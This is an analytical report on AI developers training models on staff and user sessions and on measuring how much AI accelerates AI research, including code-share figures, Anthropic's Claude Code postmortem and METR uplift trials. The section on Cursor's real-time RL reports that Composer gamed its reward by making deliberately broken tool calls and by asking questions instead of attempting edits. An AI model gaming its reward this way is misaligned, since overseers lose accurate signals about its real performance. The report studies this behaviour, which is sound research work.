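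OpenAI has disclosed even less about its staff. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company may train on the interactions of people who use products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to their privacy settings. It does not mention employees. OpenAI ticked "no" when asked whether it had used interactions with the model itself for training, whereas Anthropic ticked "yes" for Opus 5. Read literally, OpenAI's answer would rule out training GPT-6 Astra on staff sessions with early versions of the model. But OpenAI may not count its staff as users, and sessions with older models would fall under a different question, to which it answered "yes".

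The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists other models that the lab believes need a public summary but for which it could not find one. These include Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and many of Google's models.

GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft, has been more open. In 2026 it announced that over the past year it had trained the models for Copilot, its coding assistant, on interaction data from Microsoft employees. It reported "meaningful improvements", including that programmers accepted more of the suggestions in several programming languages. GitHub gave no figures, and it had a reason to present the results well because it was asking its users to let it train on their data too.

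### Training on strangers' reactions

The company behind the code editor Cursor has published a much fuller account of how it learns from outside users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor gives users the current version of Composer, its coding model, and collects billions of tokens from their sessions. Software converts the users' reactions into rewards, and a round of reinforcement learning adjusts all the model's weights. The team then runs its test suites and releases the new version if it finds no serious regression.

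Coding models are usually trained in simulated environments. Cursor's researchers argue that a programmer's computer is fairly easy to simulate but the programmer is hard to simulate, and that training on real sessions avoids this problem. Because the reward is noisy, it is important to train on the sessions quickly, while they still come from the version of the model being trained. This makes training less likely to push a behavior past the point where users benefit.

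Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving some users the updated model and others the old one. With the updated model, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and response delays fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest and self-reported, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published as much about the effect of training models on staff sessions. The cycle also shows that a small adjustment to a finished model's weights can be nearly as quick as a prompt change, though a new pretraining run takes much longer.

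Automatic rewards also caused problems. Cursor at first threw out any session in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed request to read a file. On a task it was likely to fail, the model could avoid a bad reward by making a broken call, and training strengthened that habit. The team fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Part of the reward also depended on the quality of the model's edits, so asking the user a question was safer than attempting a risky edit. The model began to ask more and edit less, until the team noticed the drop in edits and changed the reward. This is also a reason for caution about OpenAI's count of clarifying questions, since a quirk in training can change how many questions a model asks.

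An engineer who reports a failure to a colleague can explain what the agent should have done. Cursor now gets most of the data for improving its model from outside users. Each gives only a faint signal, such as a deleted edit, but Cursor has enough users to make up for this. Its own staff set the standard for the model. According to AI Engineer, which runs conferences for software developers, users liked the speed of an early prototype but did not find it capable enough for daily work. Cursor then built a benchmark from its own code and aimed for a model that its own developers would choose every day.

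### What Anthropic's staff missed in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, many customers complained that Claude Code had gotten worse. On 23 April, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem that traces the complaints to three separate changes.

| Change | In effect | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Users found the tool less intelligent |
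| Deleting old reasoning when a user resumed an idle session | 26 March to 10 April | Faster, cheaper restarts | A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn |
| A limit on the length of the model's messages | 16 to 20 April | Less wordy output | Worse code |

The first change, a misjudgment rather than a bug, lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Reasoning effort controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers, and at the high setting some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's internal tests showed that medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. The tests may well have been accurate, but they couldn't measure how much customers would mind the loss of capability. Anthropic added notices explaining how to switch back, but most users stayed on the default. The company restored the old setting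 after almost five weeks.

The second fault is more instructive because Anthropic's staff were using the product the whole time. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so on later turns the model has a record of why it made each edit. After an hour without activity, the system has to process the whole conversation again, and Anthropic tried to save time and money by deleting the old reasoning once at that point. A bug repeated the deletion on every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it forget things and repeat itself. Their usage limits also seemed to run out faster, probably because the repeated deletions stopped the system from reusing text it had already processed.

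This change had passed code review by people and by software, several kinds of automated test, and internal use. The bug appeared only in sessions left idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce at Anthropic. One, on how the servers queued messages, ran only internally. The other changed how the tool displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most terminal sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Finding the cause took more than a week.

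The third change was meant to shorten Claude Opus 4.7's responses, which tend to be long. Engineers added a line to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, in most cases, 100 words in a final answer. They tested it internally for several weeks and saw no decline in the evaluations they had chosen. After the release, they removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with the length limit in place, and they withdrew the limit at once. Running the broader set before release could have caught the problem, which several weeks of staff use had not.

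Anthropic had started looking into complaints in early March, but each change affected different users at different times, and the reports were hard to tell from the usual variation in feedback. Neither staff use nor the company's tests reproduced the problems at first. The company had the same difficulty in August 2025. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how early reports of worse answers looked like normal variation, and the company opened an investigation only late that month. In the 2026 case, Anthropic credits the customers who used the tool's feedback command or posted examples that engineers could reproduce.

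LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) accuses Anthropic of silently making Claude Code worse for seven weeks. "Silently" is unfair to the first change, which Anthropic had explained in a message inside the tool, but customers did wait until late April for a full account. Anthropic wrote that account to win back annoyed customers, which is a reason for caution about its assurance that it never degrades its models on purpose. Its admission that its own staff had used the tool without catching the faults is more credible, because it is awkward for a company that promotes Claude Code as a tool its engineers depend on.

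All three faults were in the harness and its settings, and Willison (2026) noted that the models themselves did not cause them. The episode is therefore little evidence of how well staff use guides training. It shows that heavy internal use can fail to prevent faults even in the part of the product that a developer can repair within days.

Anthropic promised to test every prompt change more broadly, to release risky changes gradually, and to have more of its staff use exactly the same version as the public. But staff normally use a version with new features, and those who switch to the public version no longer test them. The company also ran its automated reviewer on the code that had caused the second fault. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. That is encouraging, but a fairer test would also count how often the reviewer reports bugs in code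 that works.

### Tuning to what staff like

Staff can also steer a product in ways that suit them but not other users. Wu saw little use for remote control, a feature that lets people direct a session on their laptop from their phone, because she started her tasks in the cloud. After the release, many people told her they left their laptops plugged in at night and ran several sessions from the couch. Some of her colleagues had liked the feature from the start, so in this case a large and varied staff made up for one manager's habits.

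New users are harder for any group of employees to represent. Claude Code has a separate tool for editing files, partly so that it can show users each change and ask for approval. Most people at Anthropic now use auto mode and hardly need this display. Wu thinks the team could probably remove the tool without harming these employees, but the team has kept it because new users like it. If the team had applied a retention threshold that counted only employees, it might have removed the tool.

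The same bias could enter the model's behavior. An experienced engineer running five agents will be annoyed when one stops to ask whether to continue, but someone who can't judge the code may need that pause. If researchers optimize a model against tests that come mainly from engineers' complaints, the next model could check in less often with everyone, and this would count as an improvement on those tests.

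Training directly on staff sessions would probably make the bias stronger. Jackson and colleagues note that learning from one group's interactions naturally specialises a model for that group, and they hope to offer this to companies whose code is unusual. An AI developer's own training code is also unusual. After a year of training on data from Microsoft employees, GitHub decided to collect sessions from its individual subscribers unless they opted out. One reason it gave was that the models could then improve on a wider range of uses.

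## How much of the engineering and research the models do

How much models speed up AI research by doing staff's work depends on how much work R&D staff hand to them and how much of it they finish. AI developers have published more about code than about research, because code is easy to count. It is harder to measure whether a model chose a good experiment, so the evidence on research comes from small tests and from ratings by other models.

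### Shares of code

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase, which excludes drafts, scripts and experiments. Anthropic says the share was in the low single digits before it released Claude Code in February 2025. In the autumn of 2026, the company reported in an amended S-1 that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), an item on a Chinese financial news site. An S-1 is the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public.

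Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave investors similar percentages in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI does not give such a percentage in its September 2026 account of its research organisation. It reports that its researchers contribute code faster than before, but calls the amount of code "relatively easy to gather, but hard to interpret".

| Developer | Date | Share written by AI | What the developer counted | Source |
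|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2024 | Over 25% | New code that AI generated and engineers accepted | Pichai |
| Google | April 2025 | Over 30% | Code for which engineers accepted AI suggestions | Pichai |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% | Merged lines attributed to Claude | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 90% | Contributions to the codebase | Amended S-1, via 金融界 |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | None given | Speed of researchers' code contributions | OpenAI |

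The two Google figures date from before most programmers had coding agents, so they don't show whether Google is now behind Anthropic. A bigger problem for comparing companies is that they have several ways to decide whether a model wrote a line. Suppose an engineer asks an agent for 100 lines, rewrites 40 of them by hand and merges the result. The company will count all 100 lines as the model's if it labels each change by the tool that produced it, but only 60 if it compares the final text with the model's output.

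Anthropic's 80% is a share of all merged lines, including those in files that other programs generate automatically. If Claude wrote 800 lines out of 1,000, people wrote 100 and other programs generated 100, Claude's share would be 80% of the total but 89% of the lines written by a person or a model. Anthropic adds that its attribution system has gaps, so Claude's true share in May was probably somewhat higher than the published one.

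Anthropic's leaders have also said publicly that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. By June, Anthropic had one figure above 80% and another of at least 90% because it counted different code for each. The September figure is for "contributions", which could mean lines or whole changes. Claude's share probably rose over the summer, but a change in counting may explain part of the increase. In its August risk report, the company wrote only that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code merged into production, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

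The headline of LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) misleadingly presents the figure as the share of Claude's own code that Claude writes. Claude's abilities are in its weights, which nobody writes line by line. The codebase is the software around the model, and it presumably includes customer-facing products as well as the programs that train and test models. Claude could write 90% of the codebase but a smaller or larger share of the training code.

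Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish both figures. The S-1 figure deserves a little more trust because companies can be sued over false statements in a prospectus.

### Lines per engineer

Anthropic engineers each merged about the same amount of code per day from 2021 to 2024. That amount began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as agents worked for longer on their own. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In the third quarter, engineers contributed more than 45 times the 2024 daily average, according to 金融界's report on the amended S-1.

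Anthropic gives the baseline for the eightfold increase as 2024 in one place and as 2021 to 2025 in another. Output was already rising in 2025, so the two baselines should give different multiples. The difference may be small enough to disappear in rounding, but the inconsistency suggests that eightfold is a rough figure.

If these multiples and Claude's share of the code are both right, the amount of code per engineer that Claude didn't write also grew. In this calculation, one unit is an engineer's average daily output in 2024. People and other programs produced nearly all of that unit, because Claude wrote very little merged code then. In the second quarter of 2026, the output was 8 units. If Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% was 1.6 units, more than an engineer's entire output in 2024. In the third quarter, the output was 45 units, and if Claude wrote 90% of it, the other 10% was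 4.5 units.

People almost certainly did not type more code by hand in 2026 than in 2024, let alone four times as much. One Anthropic employee said they had not written any code themselves for about five months. If people and other programs still produced one unit, Claude's share would have been 87.5% in the second quarter and 97.8% in the third. These shares are consistent with the published figures of "more than 80%" and "more than 90%", but the two measures fit well only if Claude's real share is far above the published minimum, or if the rest includes a lot of automatically generated code and work by Claude that the attribution system missed. If the September figure counts whole changes, this calculation doesn't work, because Claude's changes could be much longer than the others.

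The jump from 8 to 45 between one quarter and the next is harder to explain. Anthropic published the first figure in June, before the second quarter had ended, which could account for a small part of it. Better models and more agents must have contributed. A few heavy users can also raise an average. If nine engineers still merge 8 units a day each and a tenth runs enough agents to merge 378, the average is 45. Anthropic used the word "typical" for the eightfold increase, and if it meant the median engineer, the two figures are not comparable.

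Even an accurate count of lines would not measure how much more work engineers get done. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", and staff put the increase in their own output at around half that. An agent may write a new function where a good engineer would have reused an old one, which raises the line count. Anthropic says it does not reward people for lines of code, so they have one less reason to pad them, but agents can write more code than necessary without any incentive.

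Some of the extra code is clearly useful. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. That is about one fix per working day, which is plausible for someone tracing faults in other people's code. But no manager would have given an engineer four years for this job, so the estimate does not mean that Anthropic saved four years of paid work.

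OpenAI measures its agents' work by running time. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each researcher. Until June, the agents' total running time had been lower than the hours people worked. The Fortune article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the 3.1 figure as more than three days of "research output" for each day that researchers work, which is a mistake because running time doesn't measure output.

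OpenAI also counted experiments, which are closer to research output. In August, the number per active experimenter reached its highest level in data going back to January 2025. The rise coincided with heavier use of Codex, but OpenAI's computing power also grew a lot over the same period, and researchers with more chips would run more experiments anyway.

### Whether the code is good

Good code works, and other engineers can understand it and build on it. Anthropic has better evidence on whether Claude's code works. For a year, its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often, including on the hardest tasks.

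For the second, Anthropic relies on staff opinion. Many employees thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not everyone agreed. They were judging their employer's product, perhaps too early. Code that is hard to build on causes trouble when somebody has to change it, often many months later, and most of Claude's merged code was still quite new in mid-2026.

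Claude also reviews code at Anthropic, where an automated reviewer checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can merge. Anthropic ran this reviewer on past changes and found it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat site. This is a good result, because the checks in place at the time had missed all of these bugs. The reviewer's usefulness in practice also depends on how often it raises false alarms.

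The result may not hold for the code Anthropic merges now. In the test, skilled engineers wrote the code and Claude looked for their mistakes. Now Claude writes most of the code and another copy of Claude reviews it. If the copy that wrote the code misunderstood how a system works, the reviewing copy may misunderstand it in the same way. Human reviewers could catch such errors, but Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck because there is so much more code to read.

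### Research with a fixed goal

Models do best on the parts of a research project where the goal and the test of success are fixed in advance, and less well on decisions that nobody can score until much later.

Anthropic runs the same test on every new model. It gives Claude a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while passing a set of correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

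If the original program took an hour to run, Opus 4 would cut this to 20 minutes, the skilled person to 15 and Mythos Preview to a little over one minute. Mythos Preview found improvements that Opus 4 missed. But the human figure is the time a person needs to reach a fourfold speedup, so it doesn't show how much faster the same person could make the program in a week.

Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and cautions against reading it as a speedup of real training. Comparing models is more reliable because they all started from the same code.

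Google DeepMind applied a similar method to real training with AlphaEvolve, a coding agent it announced in May 2025. A person supplies a program and an automatic test that scores it. Google's Gemini models then propose changes to the program, and the system runs and scores each new version and builds on the best ones. Google used AlphaEvolve on a kernel that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. The agent found a better way to divide the calculation into smaller pieces, which made the kernel 23% faster and reduced Gemini's training time by 1%.

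The two percentages imply that this kernel took up only about 5% of training time. A 23% speedup cuts the kernel's running time by roughly a fifth, and a fifth of 5% is 1%. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than about 5%. A 52-fold speedup of a small program is therefore weak evidence of how much sooner a large model will be ready. Still, 1% of a frontier training run is a lot of computing power, and Gemini models helped to save it in Gemini's own training. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

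Google then applied AlphaEvolve outside its own infrastructure. In November 2025 the mathematicians Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano, working with two DeepMind researchers, reported testing it on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on it in several. In December Google began offering the system to some cloud customers. All of these uses require a program that scores each attempt automatically, so the method suits kernels and many geometry problems but does not help a team choose its next research topic.

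Reproducing published results is another task with a definite answer. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can do this when given a paper's code and data. The best systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and came close to the maximum score fifteen months later. Opus 4.5's corrected score showed that some of this improvement came from fixes to the grader and a better harness, but the models also clearly became much better at the task.

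### Open-ended work

Most of an engineer's work has no program to score it. To find out how Claude does on ordinary work, Anthropic sorted its staff's Claude Code sessions into four levels of difficulty, from trivial to open-ended. An open-ended problem has no clear specification, and the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. The crashed training jobs were one such problem. Claude found the faulty debugging flag in about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that the work would normally take two to three days.

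Claude succeeded in 76% of the open-ended sessions in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. A separate copy of Claude graded the sessions, counting one as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections.

This standard is strict about corrections, since a single one fails the session, but otherwise lenient. The grader can't detect whether a fix that looked right broke something a week later, and it may count a session the user silently abandoned as a success. The success rate also depends on which problems staff choose to give to Claude. If they have learned to keep back the kinds it can't handle, the rate will rise even if the model stays the same. They might instead have started to give it harder problems as it improved, which would hide some of the progress. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can move the figures in the short term.

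These effects can't easily explain a rise of 50 points, and OpenAI found a similar trend. It used an automated classifier to judge whether its researchers' agents succeeded, and grouped tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates in several of these groups generally rose from January to July 2026. But somebody had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

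The companies' success rates are not comparable, because Anthropic's grader would have counted many of those sessions as failures. OpenAI's figure is more useful for judging how much work a person can hand over. An agent that needs one hint during a six-hour task still saves its user a lot of time, but the user has to be there to give the hint. Kahn says these tasks took the agents four to eight hours, but OpenAI's hours are estimates of human working time.

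OpenAI has one piece of evidence that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Researchers who have trouble with the company's infrastructure can ask for help in an internal channel, and the number of new posts there has fallen. As far as OpenAI knows, the questions haven't moved to another channel run by people. Attendance also dropped at the office hours that several teams held for such problems, and one team stopped holding them. Fewer questions don't prove that the answers researchers get from agents are right, but researchers with a blocked experiment have a strong reason to go back to a colleague if the agent fails.

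Epoch AI got a less flattering result when it gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of them met the standard it expects of an employee, according to a report by Kelly Hong that Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists for November 2026. The models included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which are newer than any model in Anthropic's session data. Epoch AI doesn't train frontier models, so its tasks differ from those of an AI developer's engineers, but its staff also had no product to promote.

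### A whole research project

In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which agents ran the research from beginning to end. People chose the question, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters for AI safety because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than they are. In an experiment, a weak model can stand in for those people.

The score for this problem has a natural floor and ceiling. The floor is how well the weak supervisor does by itself, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. The researchers measured what part of the gap each method recovered:

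recovered share = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For example, if the weak model gets 60% of questions right and the strong model could get 80%, a method that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents recovered 97% by proposing hypotheses, testing them, sharing their findings with one another and trying again. In the example above, the people would have reached 64.6% and the agents 79.4%.

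The agents worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times as long as two people working full-time for a week. Their computing cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour, which may have been less than the cost of 800 hours of skilled labour. The comparison is therefore a fair test of what a company could buy, but it is a poor measure of how good each researcher was per hour.

More seriously, Anthropic reports that the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size the company deploys. Hundreds of hours of trial and error against one fixed score can produce a method that suits only that test, and this may have happened here. People also wrote the scoring rubric, which is a large part of the work in many research projects. So the agents showed that they can design and run experiments without help once someone has defined a numerical score, but not that they can produce a method AI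 developers would use.

### Choosing the next step

The decisions inside a project are harder to test, because nobody knows how the alternatives would have turned out. Anthropic tried to get around this by using records of its researchers' mistakes. It looked at Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which people were investigating open-ended questions, such as why a model had scored badly on a benchmark, and found 129 in which the researcher went in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. It showed various models only the work up to the point where the researcher went wrong and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

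Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%. With only 129 moments, chance could move each figure by about eight points either way, so the improvement is likely but its size is uncertain.

The selection of cases favours the models, because the researcher was already known to have chosen badly in every one. The judge had seen the researcher's choice go wrong, but couldn't see flaws in the model's suggestion that would have emerged only if someone had tried it. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. That figure may understate how well the models did, because a model that made the same good choice as the researcher would not have counted as better.

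If researchers chose badly at half of such moments, Mythos Preview's suggestion would be better about 42% of the time, a rough estimate from averaging the two results (64% and 20%). It would be better more than half the time only if researchers chose badly at more than about two thirds of these moments, and experienced researchers are unlikely to be wrong that often. The models may be more useful for a second opinion than for making all of these decisions, especially if a researcher can tell when a session is going badly and asks at that point.

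Anthropic cautiously calls the test an early signal. It also argues that weak judgement may hold models back less than expected, because most progress in AI is incremental, with researchers making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This seems true of much of the daily work, but somebody still has to decide which fixes deserve limited computing power, and a company that chooses badly can waste many well-run experiments.

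OpenAI says that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Its agents' token counts also suggest that researchers rarely hand over such decisions, but they are weaker evidence. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category of the agents' output tokens. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of the total. Planning would look small even if agents did much of it, because a decision to stop a project fits in one sentence, while the code for a single experiment can take thousands of lines.

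### Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of the work

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this figure as one of three measurements for the public, alongside the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of computing power.

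IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, explains how Anthropic arrived at the 26% figure. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into a tree with 542 nodes, of which 378 were the most specific categories. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much of the work AI does. A separate copy of Claude used these findings to rate the level of automation.

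The ratings follow Epoch AI's 0-to-5 scale. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "led", AI does most of the task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. None of the work that Anthropic measured had reached level 5. Claude at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Soni, 2026, Reuters) gives the starting point as 1% in March, which makes little difference to the trend.

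If an engineer tells an agent to find out why a training job is slow and then only checks the fix, the agent has led the work. If the engineer also suggests what to look at and rewrites half of the fix, the agent has collaborated. Many real sessions fall between these two cases, so the 26% depends on how the rating model classifies them.

A sharp cutoff can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a quarter of all tasks were just below level 4 in February because the engineer usually had to step in once. A modest improvement in the model could raise all of them to level 4 within a few months. The share of work Claude led would rise from almost nothing to a quarter, even though people would be doing only slightly less work than before. The estimate is good evidence that people supervise more and take part less than they did in February, but it doesn't mean that Claude contributes 26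 times as much.

The figure also depends on how much each category counts, so no single percentage can fully describe how much of the research a model does. If all 378 specific categories counted equally, 26% would be about 98 of them, and tidying up a dataset would count as much as planning the main training run. If categories were weighted by working hours, a task would count for less as Claude took it over, because people would spend fewer hours on it.

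Another weakness is that Claude was both investigator and judge. Two copies of one model may share the same blind spots, and both have access only to what is in the records. The records log everything an agent does but may miss an important question that researchers settle over lunch, which would tend to make Claude's part look larger than it is. However, the sample was large, and Anthropic published the awkward finding that nothing was fully autonomous along with the striking one.

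Anthropic benefits from a high figure because it impresses investors and customers and supports the case for slowing down frontier AI development, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such measurements, which would remove some of the doubts these interests raise.

METR has already made one such visit. Globaia, a website that summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic from autumn 2026, reports that AI was helping researchers but could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Researchers described "signs of life". This fits with the 26% if the work Claude leads is mostly troubleshooting, monitoring and well-defined engineering, and people still lead the work that determines how good the next model will be. Outsiders can't easily check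 this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

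## How much faster staff work with AI

An agent can do a large part of a job without saving its user much time, because someone still has to explain the job, wait for the result and check it. Anthropic has mostly asked its staff to estimate how much AI helps them in terms of labour uplift, which is how many times as much work they get done in the same time with AI as without it. With an uplift of 2x, a person finishes in one week what would take two weeks without AI.

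But getting more done doesn't always mean producing more of value, as the earlier example of the quickly built dashboard showed.

### Speed and value

An engineer can truthfully report several different uplifts for the same week. METR (2026) shows this with a small example, scaled up here to 40 hours. The engineer spends half the week writing documents, which take an hour each, and half making code changes, which take five hours each, and so produces 20 documents and 4 changes. A coding agent then cuts the time for a change to one hour but does not help with documents. The engineer still splits the week in half and now produces 20 documents and 20 changes.

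With the agent, the old week's work would take 24 hours instead of 40, an uplift of 1.67x. The new week's work would have taken 120 hours without the agent, an uplift of 3x. The gain in value is between these two figures and depends on how useful the 16 extra changes are. METR values the week at the square root of documents times changes, so increasing only one of them adds less and less value. By this formula, the value rises from 8.9 to 20, or 2.24x.

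In *Formal Uplift*, the technical note that accompanies the example, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) derive the same order for any number of tasks. They assume that a person with a fixed number of hours chooses the most valuable mix. The gain in value is at least 1.67x, because the engineer could have kept the old mix and done 1.67 times as much of it. The gain is also at most 3x. Without the agent, 40 hours would have been enough for a third of the new mix, or about 7 documents and 7 changes. The engineer chose 20 documents and 4 changes instead, so the old week must have been worth at least a third of the new one.

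Real people don't know exactly how much AI speeds up each task, and they may use it on unsuitable tasks to learn how it works. METR acknowledges that such behavior could reverse the order.

The gap between speed and value is widest when a task takes almost no time with AI. In an example from METR, a researcher spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. AI doesn't speed up the other 36 hours of work. The whole week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, so the researcher can report a speedup of 3.9x, even though perhaps nobody needed the website. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a job that people do only because AI made it quick.

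### What Anthropic's staff estimated

In the August 2025 study, Anthropic's staff put their productivity gain at 50%. The estimates have risen steeply since then.

Anthropic surveyed 16 technical staff for the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, its February 2026 report on the model's tests. Their estimates of how much AI sped up their work ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or 2x. The mean was 152%, but if only one person answered 700%, the mean of the other 15 would be about 115%. Anthropic included people in infrastructure and maintenance because earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users. It notes that those surveys produced higher estimates. The system card does not give the wording of the question.

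The next estimate came from the March 2026 poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams, which the company ran on Slack. The median respondent estimated producing about 4x as much output with Mythos Preview as without any AI model. Anthropic says this was for the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic also reports a geometric mean of about 4x in the model's system card. A geometric mean gives less weight to very high answers than an ordinary average does (for 2x and 8x, it is 4x rather than 5x), so a few enthusiasts probably don't explain the result.

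The reported uplift doubled in a month or two. Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6, but the two surveys had different respondents and possibly different questions, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the new model.

Anthropic limited the question to projects that people would have worked on anyway, which ruled out the most obvious Cadillac tasks, such as the website. But people can also change what they do within a project. A researcher investigating a bad benchmark score may make 30 charts instead of three because charts are now quick to make. METR raises this objection to an earlier estimate of AI's effect on the whole economy, in which Anthropic assumed that Claude's time savings on people's requests applied to all similar work. METR also guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys compare how long their current tasks would take with and without AI, and this comparison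 gives the highest of the three uplifts.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published in April 2026 by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, explains the strongest reading of 4x. On that reading, Anthropic would value its AI tools as much as having its technical staff work without AI but do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. That speedup would be worth much more than a staff four times as large, because large teams have to coordinate and some steps can't start until others finish.

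Redwood considers an uplift of 4x in this sense very unlikely. It guesses that the uplift is about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone, and believes that Anthropic employees who have thought carefully about this would also give a figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x. It has little confidence in these numbers and published no data to support them. Its complaint that Anthropic had not explained the poll was fair in April, but Anthropic later released more information about the poll's question and method.

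By autumn the reported speedup was about 12x. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, attributes this figure to "informal self-reports" from Anthropic staff who use internal models, but doesn't say how many people answered or what they were asked. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its investigation of Anthropic. The figure seems credible to Cotra because a rough calculation from the pace of Anthropic's models gives a similar one, about 10x.

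The 12x figure is much more plausible for the tasks staff give to agents than for all the work they did before they had AI. A 12x speedup on all that work would reduce a 40-hour week, including meetings and reading, to 3 hours and 20 minutes. In January 2026, METR (2026) used the Claude Code transcripts of seven of its own technical staff to estimate time savings of about 1.5x to 13x on tasks they did with the agent. The analyst thought that their true productivity gains were substantially lower. The METR employee with the 13x estimate was using much weaker models than Anthropic's staff were using in the autumn.

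### METR's randomised trials

To find out whether developers' estimates are right, METR ran a trial from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one, so they could not save it for the tasks that suited it best. They recorded how long each task took, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

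Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. METR reports that the developers overestimated how much time AI saved them by 40 percentage points on average, which implies they thought it was saving them about a fifth of their time.

The slowdown is out of date, because the trial took place before most programmers had adopted coding agents, but the developers' mistake is still a warning for anyone who relies on surveys. An uplift of 4x means that tasks take 75% less time. If Anthropic's staff made the same 40-point error in March 2026, the real saving would be 35%, which is an uplift of only about 1.5x. This is not a corrected estimate, because there is no good reason to expect the same error from different people with better tools and more practice. But it shows how much a 4x median depends on people's ability to judge their own time.

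METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The table below also converts the changes in time into uplifts.

| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84x |
| From August 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22x |
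| From August 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04x |

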